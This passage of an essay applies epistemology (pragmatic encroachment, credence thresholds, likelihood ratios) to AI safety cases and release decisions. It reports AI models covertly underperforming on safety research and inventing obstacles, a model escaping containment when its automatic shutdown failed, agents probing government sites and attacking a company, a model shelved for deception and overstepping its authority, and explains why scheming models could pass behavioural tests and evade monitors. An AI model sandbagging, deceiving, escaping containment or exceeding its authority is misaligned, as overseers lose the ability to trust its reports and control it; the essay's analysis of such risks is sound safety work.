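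She can also ask people to look for flaws. Barrett and colleagues want some critics to come from outside the company, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. In their cyberattack example, one objection is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Another is that staff may delay a shutdown because their bosses want the system kept online. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with objections that are likely to be right, matter a lot to the conclusion and take little effort to investigate. By their scoring, the objection about undetected attacks comes first.

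### Starting from doubt

The 10% in the manager's calculation is her estimate of the risk if she cannot rely on the safety case. It comes largely from her initial doubts, which also affect how much she should conclude from good test results.

The strength of test results as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the results are if the model is safe than if it is not. Multiplying the original odds of safety by this ratio gives the new odds. In an invented example, Bloomfield and Rushby start about 98.5% confident that some software is correct. Correct software passes the tests nearly every time, but incorrect software passes about a third of the time, partly because the testers' way of judging the results is unreliable. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 3, and a pass raises the probability that the software is correct to about 99.5%. If the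 testers first make sure that the specification is easy to test, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time, and a pass raises the probability to 99.85%. If incorrect software meant a catastrophe, only the second result would satisfy the manager's limit.

For advanced AI, the hardest possibility to rule out may be scheming, in which a model behaves well to hide aims that its developers would not accept. The 0.25% cap came with a rough estimate of how hard it would be to meet for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. By that estimate, if the model's architecture, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable, the probability of scheming might fall to about 3%, and there is perhaps a 15% chance of getting that far.

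At 3%, the odds against scheming are about 32 to 1. A risk of 0.25% requires odds of 399 to 1. The developer would therefore need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12, slightly less than the 13 in the original estimate.

Behavioural tests may not provide strong enough evidence. Suppose an honest model would always pass a certain test, while a scheming one would recognise it and pass 90% of the time. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so it would take 24 independent passes to reach a ratio of 12. But a schemer that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. If it would pass them all, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 no matter how many tests the developer runs.

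This calculation assumes that scheming always leads to catastrophe. If precautions would stop three out of four schemers, a 3% chance of scheming would mean a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, and an additional factor of about 3 would be enough. The rough estimate also accounts for such precautions, but it gives a 40% chance that they could not reduce the risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive. The manager should not simply copy the 3% for a less capable model or one that can issue only a few kinds of command. She still needs some estimate of her own, because a model can probably be honest without anyone being able to show that it is.

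### What developers have found in recent models

Recent OpenAI findings give her reason to be careful about what she infers from a model's performance. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research into making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capability research. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

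The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The finding weakens several kinds of evidence that a safety case might use, though it does not show that the model was scheming. A developer can't assume that a model which fails at a dangerous task is unable to do it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, which is a reason not to assume that a clean result for one version will hold for the next.

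Looking inside the model might provide evidence that is more independent of its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's researchers had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but were having more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they can add to a safety case, but they cannot supply the thorough understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby say critical systems need.

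In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on a frontier model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model seems misaligned. OpenAI says aviation's rigour is hard to match because AI models develop new complexities at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can learn a great deal from earlier aircraft, but AI developers can be less sure that what they learned from the last model still holds.

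OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 after the company paused some of its training, describes several layers of protection. OpenAI contains research models in isolated environments, tests and monitors models its staff use, and adds protections against misuse when it releases models to the public. It also requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

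Several layers are better than one, but their combined strength depends on whether they would fail together. For example, OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. If those models also did worse on safety work without reporting it, they might make only weak attempts to break the containment and then report that it was sound. Human testers, or models from another developer, would be a more independent check.

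### Stating how confident one is

Most of these details may have disappeared by the time a safety case reaches the decision-makers. Barrett and colleagues propose several ways to tell them how confident they should be. The first, taken from Bloomfield and Rushby, is a "sentencing statement", in which the assessor explains why she judges the claim to be true, how she looked for reasons to doubt it, and what evidence would prove her wrong. An assessor who had to write one for the grid could not easily leave out that all the tests took place in a simulator.

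Barrett and colleagues would add a diagram that shows at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far experts agree, and a numerical confidence. A single number could hide the difference between a good argument from poor data and a poor argument from good data. Decision-makers also need definitions of terms such as "unacceptable risk", and Barrett and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether people understand the diagrams.

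It also matters where the numbers come from. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who estimate probabilities and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The researchers like this approach because others can repeat it and inspect the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and similar models may make the same mistakes.

Finally, they recommend stating the chance of failure rather than the chance of success, because people take more risks when they hear the positive version. If the manager told her directors that the model was 99.4% likely to be safe, they would probably approve it. She should instead tell them that there is a 0.6% chance of a catastrophe this year, that the company's limit is 0.25%, and that most of the risk comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong.

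## What to believe, say and do when the evidence falls short

Before the directors vote on the grid, they ask an outside assessor to read the safety case. She trusts the simulator less than the manager does, and her credence that the model is safe is only 0.97. The company requires more than 0.9975. She thinks the model is very probably safe, but she puts the risk of a catastrophe at 3%, which is 12 times the company's limit.

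### Suspending belief at 97%

The assessor should keep her credence where it is, because it reflects her evidence and the company's limit is not new evidence about the model. If she lowered it to 0.9 as a precaution, and the directors then applied their strict limit to her figure, they would be counting the harm of a blackout twice.

The stakes matter when she considers treating the model's safety as settled. Under Fantl and McGrath's condition, she would not be justified, because the remaining 3% changes what she should recommend. She should suspend belief, believing neither that the model is safe nor that it is unsafe. A purist could disagree and still accept most of the advice below about what to say and do.

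Someone can be 97% confident of something without believing it. If Friedman's example used five coins, the credence that they did not all land heads would be about 0.97, and it would still make sense to go and look.

Suspending belief is also different from believing that the model is unsafe. The assessor's credence that it is unsafe is 0.03, and nobody should believe outright something she thinks is 97% likely to be false. Fantl and McGrath's condition rules out this belief too. If the model were unsafe, the company should give up on connecting this version rather than test it further. But given what the assessor knows, further tests may well be worthwhile.

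She can still believe outright that the model passed its trials, that the evidence falls short of the company's limit, and that a 3% risk of a catastrophic blackout is too high when the old control system works well. These beliefs are enough to base a recommendation on.

### What the assessor can recommend

Suppose the company's limit comes from a gain to the region of $50 million if the model is safe and a loss of $19.95 billion if it is not. At a credence of 0.97, the expected value of connecting the model is

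0.97 × $50 million − 0.03 × $19,950 million = −$550 million

so the company should not connect it now if it can simply keep the old system.

The company could look for more evidence. Suppose there is a test that a safe model would always pass and an unsafe one would pass only 1 time in 20. A pass would raise the assessor's credence that the model is safe to about 0.9985, which is above the limit. If the company connected the model only after a pass, the expected value would be about $18.6 million, so the test is worth running if the test and the delay together cost less than that.

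A slightly weaker test could be worthless. If an unsafe model would pass 1 time in 10, a pass would raise her credence only to about 0.997, so the company would have to refuse to connect the model whatever the result. It would be wasting its money unless it planned to combine this test with others. Before she recommends a test, she should ask whether any possible result would change the decision.

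The company could also narrow the use, for example by letting the model run only one district that has its own emergency generators. If the possible gain there is $10 million and the possible loss is $300 million, the threshold is about 0.968, so a credence of 0.97 that the model is safe there is just enough. Her credence might be higher for the district, because the model would have fewer ways to cause harm, but she would have to assess the whole grid separately.

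Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks, and they saw failures that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staff might not have found these failures in a simulator, but they had to accept some real risk to find them through use.

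Waiting makes sense when the company expects better evidence or lower stakes. Researchers may develop better ways to look inside the model, or hospitals may install generators that would reduce the harm from a blackout. But if nobody is working on either, the assessor's credence will probably still be 0.97 next year, and the region will have gone without the benefits.

Finally, the company could connect the model while saying openly that nobody has established that it is safe. If the old system is reliable, this would still be a bad decision, because the expected loss would still be $550 million. But if the old system is failing and keeping it would cost the region $1 billion, connecting the model would be the better choice, even though the assessor's credence is still 0.97. Being open about the risk would give hospitals a reason to service their generators, and residents and regulators a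 chance to object.

### What a safety statement commits the speaker to

The directors may remember only one sentence of the assessor's report, so the wording matters. She might be tempted by any of these:

| Statement | What it commits her to | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It is safe." | The model would not cause a catastrophe in this use. | Proof that it would cause one |
| "It is very probably safe." | The evidence makes a catastrophe very unlikely. | Proof that the evidence supports a much higher risk |
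| "We found no sign of danger." | The assessors looked and found nothing worrying. | A warning sign in their own records |

She should not make the first statement. Many philosophers think people should flatly assert only what they know, and she doesn't know the model is safe, since she has suspended belief about it. The second statement is true, but it could describe a credence of 0.97 or 0.9999, and a director could easily take it as permission to go ahead.

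The third statement, that the assessor found no sign of danger, is weaker than it sounds. Suppose her credence that the model is safe was 0.94 before the last round of tests, and the tests would miss half of all unsafe models. A clean result raises her credence only to 0.97. An assessor who hardly looked could also truthfully make the same statement.

Two American agencies worded their statements differently after incidents involving AI agents and government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a Securities and Exchange Commission spokesperson as saying that "no nonpublic information was accessed". The Department of Education said it had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". The Commission's statement would be false if investigators later discovered that an agent had seen a private record,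 but the Department's could still be true even if they discovered damage to its databases, because it covers only what the Department had found at the time.

Developers' statements about catastrophic risk are often closer to the second kind. For example, METR agreed with the developer's conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Readers can see from "not negligible" that they shouldn't treat the model's safety as settled, but they can't tell from "very low" whether the risk is within their own limit.

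A developer can also take precautions against a danger before it believes the danger is real. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company's Astra model "may" have reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, and that the company was already applying its strictest security measures to work involving the model. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had changed the wording to "we now believe". OpenAI needed more evidence to say this than to tighten security, because unnecessary precautions would have done far less harm than a major cyberattack.

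The assessor could write: "I put the risk of a catastrophe this year at 3%, and the company's limit is 0.25%. I do not conclude that the model is unsafe, but the company should not treat its safety as established." The directors could then see why she won't endorse the safety claim and how far the evidence falls short.

### What developers have done

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the early evidence about Astra and a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment.

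The second pause began after a safety case failed. On September 20, a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

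The first assumption was false. The monitoring worked but did not stop the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and people had attacked the system to look for others. The pause ended on October 1. It was justified because OpenAI could no longer rely on its argument that the models were contained, even if the company didn't believe that every one of them was dangerous. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned to start a new run with improvements to alignment.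 Condon reports that the company expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

OpenAI had evidence against the model itself when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and reporting its own actions.

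OpenAI can say that a model "didn't quite meet the bar" without claiming that it would have caused a catastrophe. The results were still a good reason to hold the model back, particularly because a model that misreports its actions makes other evidence about it less reliable.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic argued that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This argument depends on how well the guardrails work, which itself needs evidence. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. This is a reason to ask for more evidence that the guardrails on its released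 models work, though it doesn't show that they are inadequate.

### Should a careful company pause alone?

There is an argument that a relatively responsible company should keep going even if it cannot show that its models are safe. It might take many years to produce a strong enough safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. A company that paused for that long would fall far behind. If it kept going, it could use its powerful models to reduce the danger from less careful companies, perhaps by improving defences against cyberattacks or speeding up safety research.

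Whether this works depends on how much danger the company could prevent. Suppose its own model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's model has a 10% chance if the company pauses. If the company keeps going and cuts the rival's risk to 5%, the total risk, assuming the two are independent, is

1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 7.85%

which is better than 10%. But if it cuts the rival's risk only to 8%, the total is about 10.8%, and it should have paused. It has to bring the rival's risk below about 7.2% to make up for the risk it adds. If its progress also made the rival hurry, it could easily make things worse.

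The leaders of each company may also think theirs is the responsible one. If they all follow this argument, no company pauses, including those whose continued work makes the world more dangerous. A company that would pause in some circumstances could make this more believable by publishing those circumstances and asking its staff to hold it to them.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports continuing to develop AI, and the company's own model still has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. A theory on which the stakes affect whether a belief is justified has to explain why pressure from a rival doesn't also justify the company in believing its model is safe.

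### How a rival could seem to make 0.97 enough

Anderson and Hawthorne raise this kind of problem with cases where someone's options change but her evidence does not, such as the birthday party and the $500 question about the train. Fantl and McGrath list other changes with the same effect, such as offering the worried passenger Super Bowl tickets if she boards, or taking away the option of boarding so that only the safe option is left.

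The last change is the most extreme. If a person has only one option, it is her best option whether or not the train stops in Foxboro, even if that option is to board. Doubt about the stop therefore makes no difference to what she should do.

Competition can change a developer's options in a similar way. Suppose a chief executive is 97% confident that a new model is safe. Releasing it would gain $1 billion if it is safe and lose $399 billion if it is not, counting everyone's gains and losses. At first, holding it back costs nothing, so she needs a credence above 0.9975 to release it. Then a rival gets close to releasing a less careful model, which would do less damage if hers were already available. Holding back now has a cost, K, in billions of dollars. Releasing is better if

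c × 1 − (1 − c) × 399 > −K

which works out to

c > (399 − K) / 400

| Cost of holding back | Credence needed to release | Is 0.97 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.9975 | No |
| $5 billion | 0.985 | No |
| $15 billion | 0.96 | Yes |
| $199 billion | 0.5 | Yes |

Once holding back costs more than $11 billion, releasing the model is the best choice both in fact and on the assumption that it is safe. If those are her only two options, the safety claim has become practically adequate. But the only change is that a rival has made progress, and she has learned nothing about her own model.

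Practical adequacy alone does not justify the chief executive's belief. But suppose 0.97 is enough to justify the belief for someone with nothing at stake. If only the high stakes kept her from being justified too, the rival's progress seems to have removed that obstacle.

OpenAI's policies show how competition can affect release decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's release might be a reason to accept more risk, but it would not make OpenAI's own model less risky.

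### What it takes to rely on a claim

Fantl and McGrath reply that practical adequacy is only one way to spell out the more basic idea that people can rely on what they know. Someone who can rely on a claim can use it as a reason, be content that it is true and feel relieved that she doesn't have to check. The father who wants to go to the birthday party may reasonably take a chance on the bank being open on Saturday, but he should still worry that it won't be.

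The chief executive is in the same position. She may have to release the model, but she can't rest content that it is safe. This becomes clear if she has even one more decision to make. Suppose holding back costs $15 billion, and for $500 million she could add a monitoring system that would prevent half the loss if the model is unsafe. Her options have these expected values:

| Option | Expected value |
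|---|---|
| Hold the model back | −$15 billion |
| Release it without monitoring | −$11 billion |
| Release it with monitoring | About −$5.5 billion |

She should release the model with monitoring. But if she assumed it was safe, she should save the $500 million. The remaining 3% therefore affects what she should do, and her belief fails even the original test of practical adequacy. Real developers face similar choices. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, which would be hard to justify if the company could assume they would behave well.

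The case is harder if the chief executive has no precautions available and can only release the model or hold it back. Fantl and McGrath suggest asking what a person should prefer if her options were different. The passenger who faces a $500 charge should still prefer to ask about the train if the attendant agrees to answer for free. Similarly, the chief executive should prefer to test her model further if the rival pauses. She would have no reason to prefer this if she assumed the model was safe.

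But they can't count every imaginary choice. If the relaxed passenger's career came to depend on reaching Foxboro, she too should prefer to ask more questions, yet they want to say that she knows now that the train stops there. They therefore count only choices she could face without losing that knowledge. For choices with added drawbacks or missing options, they admit that they have no solid argument beyond intuition for which ones count.

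Their reply is good enough to block the conclusion that the rival's progress justifies believing the model is safe. It explains why the chief executive should keep worrying about the model after she releases it, and in most realistic cases she will have some precaution to consider. But it doesn't give a precise test for when someone can rely on a claim, so we risk deciding that she can't rely on it only because it already seems clear that she doesn't know it.

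Fantl and McGrath also accept that lowering the stakes can sometimes restore knowledge. If the worried passenger's interview is cancelled, she may come to know that the train stops in Foxboro, even though she has learned nothing about its route. Similarly, the grid manager might become justified in believing the model is safe when the directors cancel the project.

They argue that purists face similar discomfort. Suppose you know that a politician is honest, but then hackers publish emails that seem to show she took money from her foundation. When the emails turn out to be forgeries, you can again know that she is honest, although returning to full confidence may feel too quick. The case shows that such feelings can mislead. But learning that the emails were forged removes a reason to doubt her honesty, whereas the cancelled interview has no bearing on where the train stops.

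### Deploying without believing

The chief executive can be justified in releasing the model without being justified in believing that it is safe. Her reason should be that holding it back would probably do more harm. She could defend that reason with evidence about the rival, but she needs evidence about her own model to defend the claim that it is safe. Her staff might work more enthusiastically if she told them the matter was settled, but that would not make the model less likely to cause a catastrophe.

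Keeping the two questions apart affects what she does next. If she remembers the 3% risk, she will keep monitoring the model and paying people to look for faults. She will also tell customers about the risk, so that a hospital doesn't use the model assuming it has been shown to be safe.

It also affects what she does if the competition eases. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and wants developers to agree on thresholds at which all of them must show that their safeguards are adequate before proceeding (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Suppose the rival signs such an agreement and stops work on its careless model. Holding back would again have no downside, and 0.97 would no longer be enough. If the chief executive had released her model only because of the rival, she would see that she now had to withdraw it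 or find better evidence, but if she had come to believe it was safe, she would probably leave it running.

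## Can the benefits of optimism lower the bar?

Believing that a finished model is safe won't make it safer, but the attitude of researchers who are still trying to solve alignment may affect whether they succeed.

### The practical case for optimism

Mudry (2021), in *Two Shapes of Pragmatism*, describes a Roman athlete at the Olympic Games who is likely to perform better if he believes he will win. In a second example, the athlete has heard that a rival from Gaul has a magic potion, and believing that the rival will win demoralises him and makes him perform worse. According to reasons pragmatism, these effects are genuine reasons for him to believe he will win in the first case and to suspend judgment about whether his rival will win in the second.

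The same argument seems to apply to alignment research, where much more is at stake. The work takes years, many ideas fail, and people able to do it could easily find other jobs. Suppose researchers have a 40% chance of solving alignment in time if they believe they can, but only a 30% chance if they don't, because doubters gradually leave. If failure could kill billions of people, those ten percentage points matter far more than whether a few thousand researchers believe more than their evidence supports.

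In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that fear is not enough to motivate people and that they also need hope. Most of the essay relies on evidence rather than the benefits of hope. For example, he gives reasons to expect that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If those reasons are good, they support his prediction even if nobody finds it inspiring, whereas the value of hope is not evidence for any prediction.

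People may even owe one another some optimism. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, describe a friend who has just started a PhD. She is an average student in a field where about one in four never finish, so you suspend judgment about whether she will. They think you may wrong her if you are doubting her commitment. An alignment researcher might similarly feel let down by a sceptical colleague. But the friend has about a three in four chance of finishing, based on the records of many earlier students. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so there is no such record to support optimism about alignment.

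Sometimes a belief helps make itself true. The philosopher William James imagined a mountaineer who can save himself only by making a dangerous leap, and who is likely to fall if he doubts himself. Suppose he would make it 90% of the time if he were confident and 40% of the time if he weren't. Once he is confident and knows how much that helps, he has good evidence that he will make the leap. His confidence gives him more evidence without lowering the standard that evidence has to meet. The researchers' optimism helps them much less. It raises their chance of success from 30% to 40%, so even the optimists should expect to fail.

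People can have good reason to try to solve alignment without believing outright that it can be solved. Suppose a foundation could spend $1 billion on research that, if alignment can be solved, would cut the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The research would be worth $5 billion in that case, so the foundation should fund it if its credence that alignment can be solved is above 0.2.

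Researchers may not need outright belief either. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, points out that people often use "believe" to mean little more than a best guess. A taxi passenger can say she believes her flight leaves from terminal 7, but that she isn't sure and wants to check. A researcher who says she believes alignment can be solved may mean only that this is her best guess, and that may be enough to keep her working.

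People can also control how much a doubt affects them, although nobody can decide to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, even for $1 million. Fogal, drawing on work by Soter, explains that people can choose what to investigate and can stop their beliefs from having their usual effects on attention and planning. A researcher who thinks her project will probably fail can put that thought aside while she designs her next experiment and return to it when she decides whether to continue.

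### Two different beliefs

"Alignment can be solved" means that people could find a method that works. "This system is aligned" means that they have already succeeded with a particular model. The two beliefs have very different benefits and dangers:

| | "Alignment can be solved" | "This system is aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| What people gain by believing it | They keep working on a hard problem | They worry less and spend less on monitoring |
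| What they risk if it is false | Years of fruitless research | A catastrophe |
| What they risk by doubting it if it is true | Giving up on a problem they could have solved | Unnecessary tests and delays |

Most of the benefits of optimism come from believing that the project can succeed, while the catastrophic harm comes mostly from wrongly believing that a particular system is safe. So a research director can encourage hope about the project and still insist on strict tests of each model. Similarly, an engineer can be sure that it is possible to build a safe bridge across a river and still refuse to open the one in front of her.

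Optimism about a finished system doesn't have the benefits that optimism about research does. Training has already shaped the model, so trusting its objectives won't improve them. That trust may even do harm, because people who believe the model is aligned have less reason to look for faults and fix them.

Hope about solving alignment can also be dangerous if it encourages a developer to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. Believing that alignment can be solved is a reason to do the research, but it is little evidence that building the system now is safe. The decision to build also depends on believing that someone will solve alignment in time, and a solvable problem can still take fifty years. Whether anyone solves it in time depends partly on what developers do, so they can't take a timely solution as given when they decide how fast to go.

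### When one belief affects the other

If this system is aligned, it is possible to align at least some systems like it. The reverse doesn't follow, because people might be able to solve alignment without having solved it for this system.

Hope about the project can still affect how people judge a system. Suppose a team has spent five years on a method and then tests the first model trained with it. The results are equally likely whether or not the model is aligned, but the hopeful researchers treat them as three times as likely if it is. If they started out 50% confident that the model was aligned, they would be over 96% confident after three such tests, even though the results gave them no evidence either way. They could guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would count against the model, and by asking people with no stake in the method to interpret the tests.

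Strict standards can in turn discourage researchers, who may conclude after repeated failed safety cases that the whole project is hopeless. Their director should explain what each failure shows. A safety case that failed because the company had run too few tests is no evidence about whether alignment can be solved. But if ten quite different methods have all produced deceptive models, the researchers should become less hopeful, even if this makes them less productive.

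The two beliefs are hardest to separate when a developer wants an AI model to do the alignment research, because the project's success then depends on whether that model does honest work. A developer can't assume that it will, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Even someone who cares only about the project should therefore require strong evidence before trusting the model, because flawed research could mislead everyone who relies on it. The developer can still use the model for tasks whose results people can check.

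### Can one count the risks but not the bribes?

A defender of pragmatic encroachment can say that a possible catastrophe raises the standard for believing a system is safe, but a bonus for believing it doesn't change that standard. In 2020 the philosopher Alex Worsnip argued that this combination, which he calls moderate pragmatism, may be unstable.

In one of Worsnip's examples, which Fogal repeats, you have strong but not infallible evidence that a game starts at 3pm, and a millionaire offers you $1 million if you can avoid believing it. Worsnip thinks it would be "wild" to suggest that the offer affects what you are epistemically justified in believing. But a possible blackout isn't evidence about the grid model, just as the offer isn't evidence about the start time. Anyone who thinks the blackout can affect whether the manager's belief is justified therefore needs to explain why the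 offer can't affect whether yours is.

A popular answer is that stakes play a different role from reasons. Worsnip pictures a beaker that fills as you gain evidence, with a line marking how much you need. High stakes raise the line without changing the amount of liquid. This explains how a blackout could matter without being evidence, but it doesn't yet explain why a bribe couldn't move the line too.

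A defender of encroachment might add that only the harm from acting on a false belief can change how much evidence the belief needs. The millionaire will pay you whether or not the game starts at 3pm, so his offer wouldn't count. In reply, Worsnip adapts Pascal's wager, in which the chance of heaven or hell is supposed to give people a reason to believe in God. *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* (Leary 2021) describes Worsnip's version. If God exists, you will go to heaven if you pray every night, and to hell if you believe that he doesn't exist and so don't pray every night. If God doesn't exist, nothing happens either way.

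The harm now has the same structure as in the bank case, where Hannah loses her home only if she relies on the bank being open on Saturday and it is closed. Yet many people would still see the threat of hell as the wrong kind of reason to doubt atheism. According to Quanbeck and Worsnip, Worsnip concludes that none of the most promising principles allows the ordinary risks of error while excluding every kind of bribe, threat and Pascalian wager.

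If Worsnip is right, the manager can't easily use a possible blackout to argue that a credence of 0.97 is too low while refusing to consider the benefits of optimism. A colleague could reply that the company's staff will work better if they believe the model is safe, so perhaps 0.97 is enough. Worsnip's argument implies that defenders of encroachment must let all practical considerations affect epistemic justification. As Leary points out, it doesn't imply that the benefits of optimism are themselves reasons to believe.

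Quanbeck and Worsnip note that, on some versions of encroachment, the threshold for belief falls when not believing would have bad consequences. Researchers who would lose heart without optimism might then need less evidence to believe they will solve alignment in time. But there must be some limit to how far the threshold can fall. Quanbeck and Worsnip are inclined to think that nobody may believe something with a credence of 0.5 or below, which would rule out this belief for researchers whose chance of success is only 40% even when they are optimistic.

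### Risks and costs

Sarzano's *In Defence of Moderate Pragmatism* replies that a principle based on Sarah Moss's distinction between the risks and the costs of believing does succeed. A belief is risky if acting on it when it is false could do harm. It is costly if merely having it does harm, whether or not it is true. Moss holds that the risks can affect whether a belief is justified, but the costs can't.

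On this principle, a blackout counts because it could happen if the manager relied on the model and the model was unsafe. Her bonus doesn't count, because she would get it just for believing the model was safe. Better staff morale doesn't count either, because the staff would feel better whether or not the model was safe.

The modified wager is still awkward for the principle, because hell is a risk in Moss's sense. A defender could accept that the threat of hell makes it harder to be justified in believing that God doesn't exist. Leary mentions Matthew Benton's suggestion that even Pascal's original wager might be a case of pragmatic encroachment. But this response is hard to accept, because if hell is infinitely bad, someone who faced the modified wager would need to be certain that God doesn't exist to be justified in believing it.

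The principle also needs an explanation of why risks matter and costs don't. Fritz's *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind* suggests one, though not as a reply to Worsnip. To withhold belief is to leave a question open in your future reasoning, so a good reason to withhold belief shows why you should leave the question open. For example, César vaguely remembers parking legally, but hears that a murderous traffic officer will kill five people if his car is parked illegally. He should keep in mind that it might be when he decides whether to go and check. But a demon's promise to give $1 million to charity if he withholds belief about whether 2 + 2 = 4 isn't a reason to treat the sum as an open question.

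Fritz's explanation fits the grid example well. The possibility of a blackout gives the manager a reason to keep asking what will happen if the model fails, while her bonus and her colleagues' morale give her no reason to stop.

Someone could still design a bribe that works like an ordinary stake. Suppose a sponsor offers the region $600 million if the company connects the model and it proves safe. The payment is part of what the region gains if the model is safe, just like cheaper electricity, and doesn't reward anyone for believing anything. With the assessor's earlier figures, it raises the gain from $50 million to $650 million and lowers the credence needed to connect the model from 0.9975 to about 0.968, so her credence of 0.97 is just high enough.

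The offer is a good reason to connect the model, but it would be absurd for it to also justify believing that the model is safe. Moss's distinction doesn't rule out this result, because the payment is for connecting the model rather than for believing it is safe. As with the rival's progress, defenders of encroachment have to fall back on Fantl and McGrath's point that people must be able to rely on what they know.

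### Bosses and bears

Leary avoids Worsnip's problem by denying that practical considerations affect epistemic justification. When Hannah has a mortgage payment due, she is still epistemically justified in believing that the bank will be open on Saturday. But the danger of losing her home is a practical reason not to believe it. If we count both kinds of reason, she ought to withhold belief. Leary thinks that our intuitions about high-stakes cases reflect this overall judgment, and that philosophers have mistaken it for a judgment about whether the evidence justifies the belief.

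Leary supports this view by comparing belief with other attitudes. In one example, Adima has abundant evidence that her boss, Bob, is admirable, but there is a small chance that he is secretly a sexual harasser. If she admires him, she will stay late at work, when he could harass her with nobody around. Leary thinks this gives Adima a practical reason not to admire Bob but doesn't make her admiration unjustified, because it isn't evidence about what he is like.

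Similarly, imagine a species of blue bear that attacks people who aren't afraid of it. A biologist named Fae meets a small bear and is very confident that it belongs to a harmless species, so she isn't afraid. The slight chance that it is a young blue bear gives her a practical reason to be afraid, but it doesn't show that this bear is dangerous. Leary challenges defenders of encroachment to explain why the harm from being wrong would affect the justification of beliefs if it doesn't affect the justification of fear or admiration.

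They could point out that people find it natural to stop believing something when they hear how bad a mistake would be, but very hard to stop believing it for a bribe. Leary replies that thinking about the harm makes people pay more attention to the chance that they are wrong, which is an epistemic reason to withhold belief. A manager who imagines a blackout might notice an existing gap in the tests.

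Leary also thinks that people can have an epistemic reason to withhold belief when little is at stake. Suppose you order paper towels and don't care when they arrive. The shop says they should arrive on Thursday and promises to confirm the date by email. The coming email seems to be a reason not to make up your mind about the date yet. A manager who will receive new test results next week has the same reason to wait, whatever the stakes and however much her staff would like an answer today.

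Belief may still differ from fear and admiration, because believing something means settling a question, and the harm from a mistake seems relevant to whether you should settle it. Leary's explanation of the intuitions also doesn't refute Fantl and McGrath's main argument, because that argument starts from a principle about knowledge and action.

But if Leary is right, both the blackout and the benefits of optimism can be practical reasons for or against believing, so the manager can consistently count both and has to compare them. At a credence of 0.97, relying on the model's safety would bring an expected loss of about $600 million. Better morale might be worth a few million, so she still ought not to believe that the model is safe. The belief that alignment can be solved may be different, because its benefits could be larger and the harm from a mistake smaller. Quanbeck and Worsnip would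 let practical considerations decide between believing and suspending judgment when the evidence permits both.

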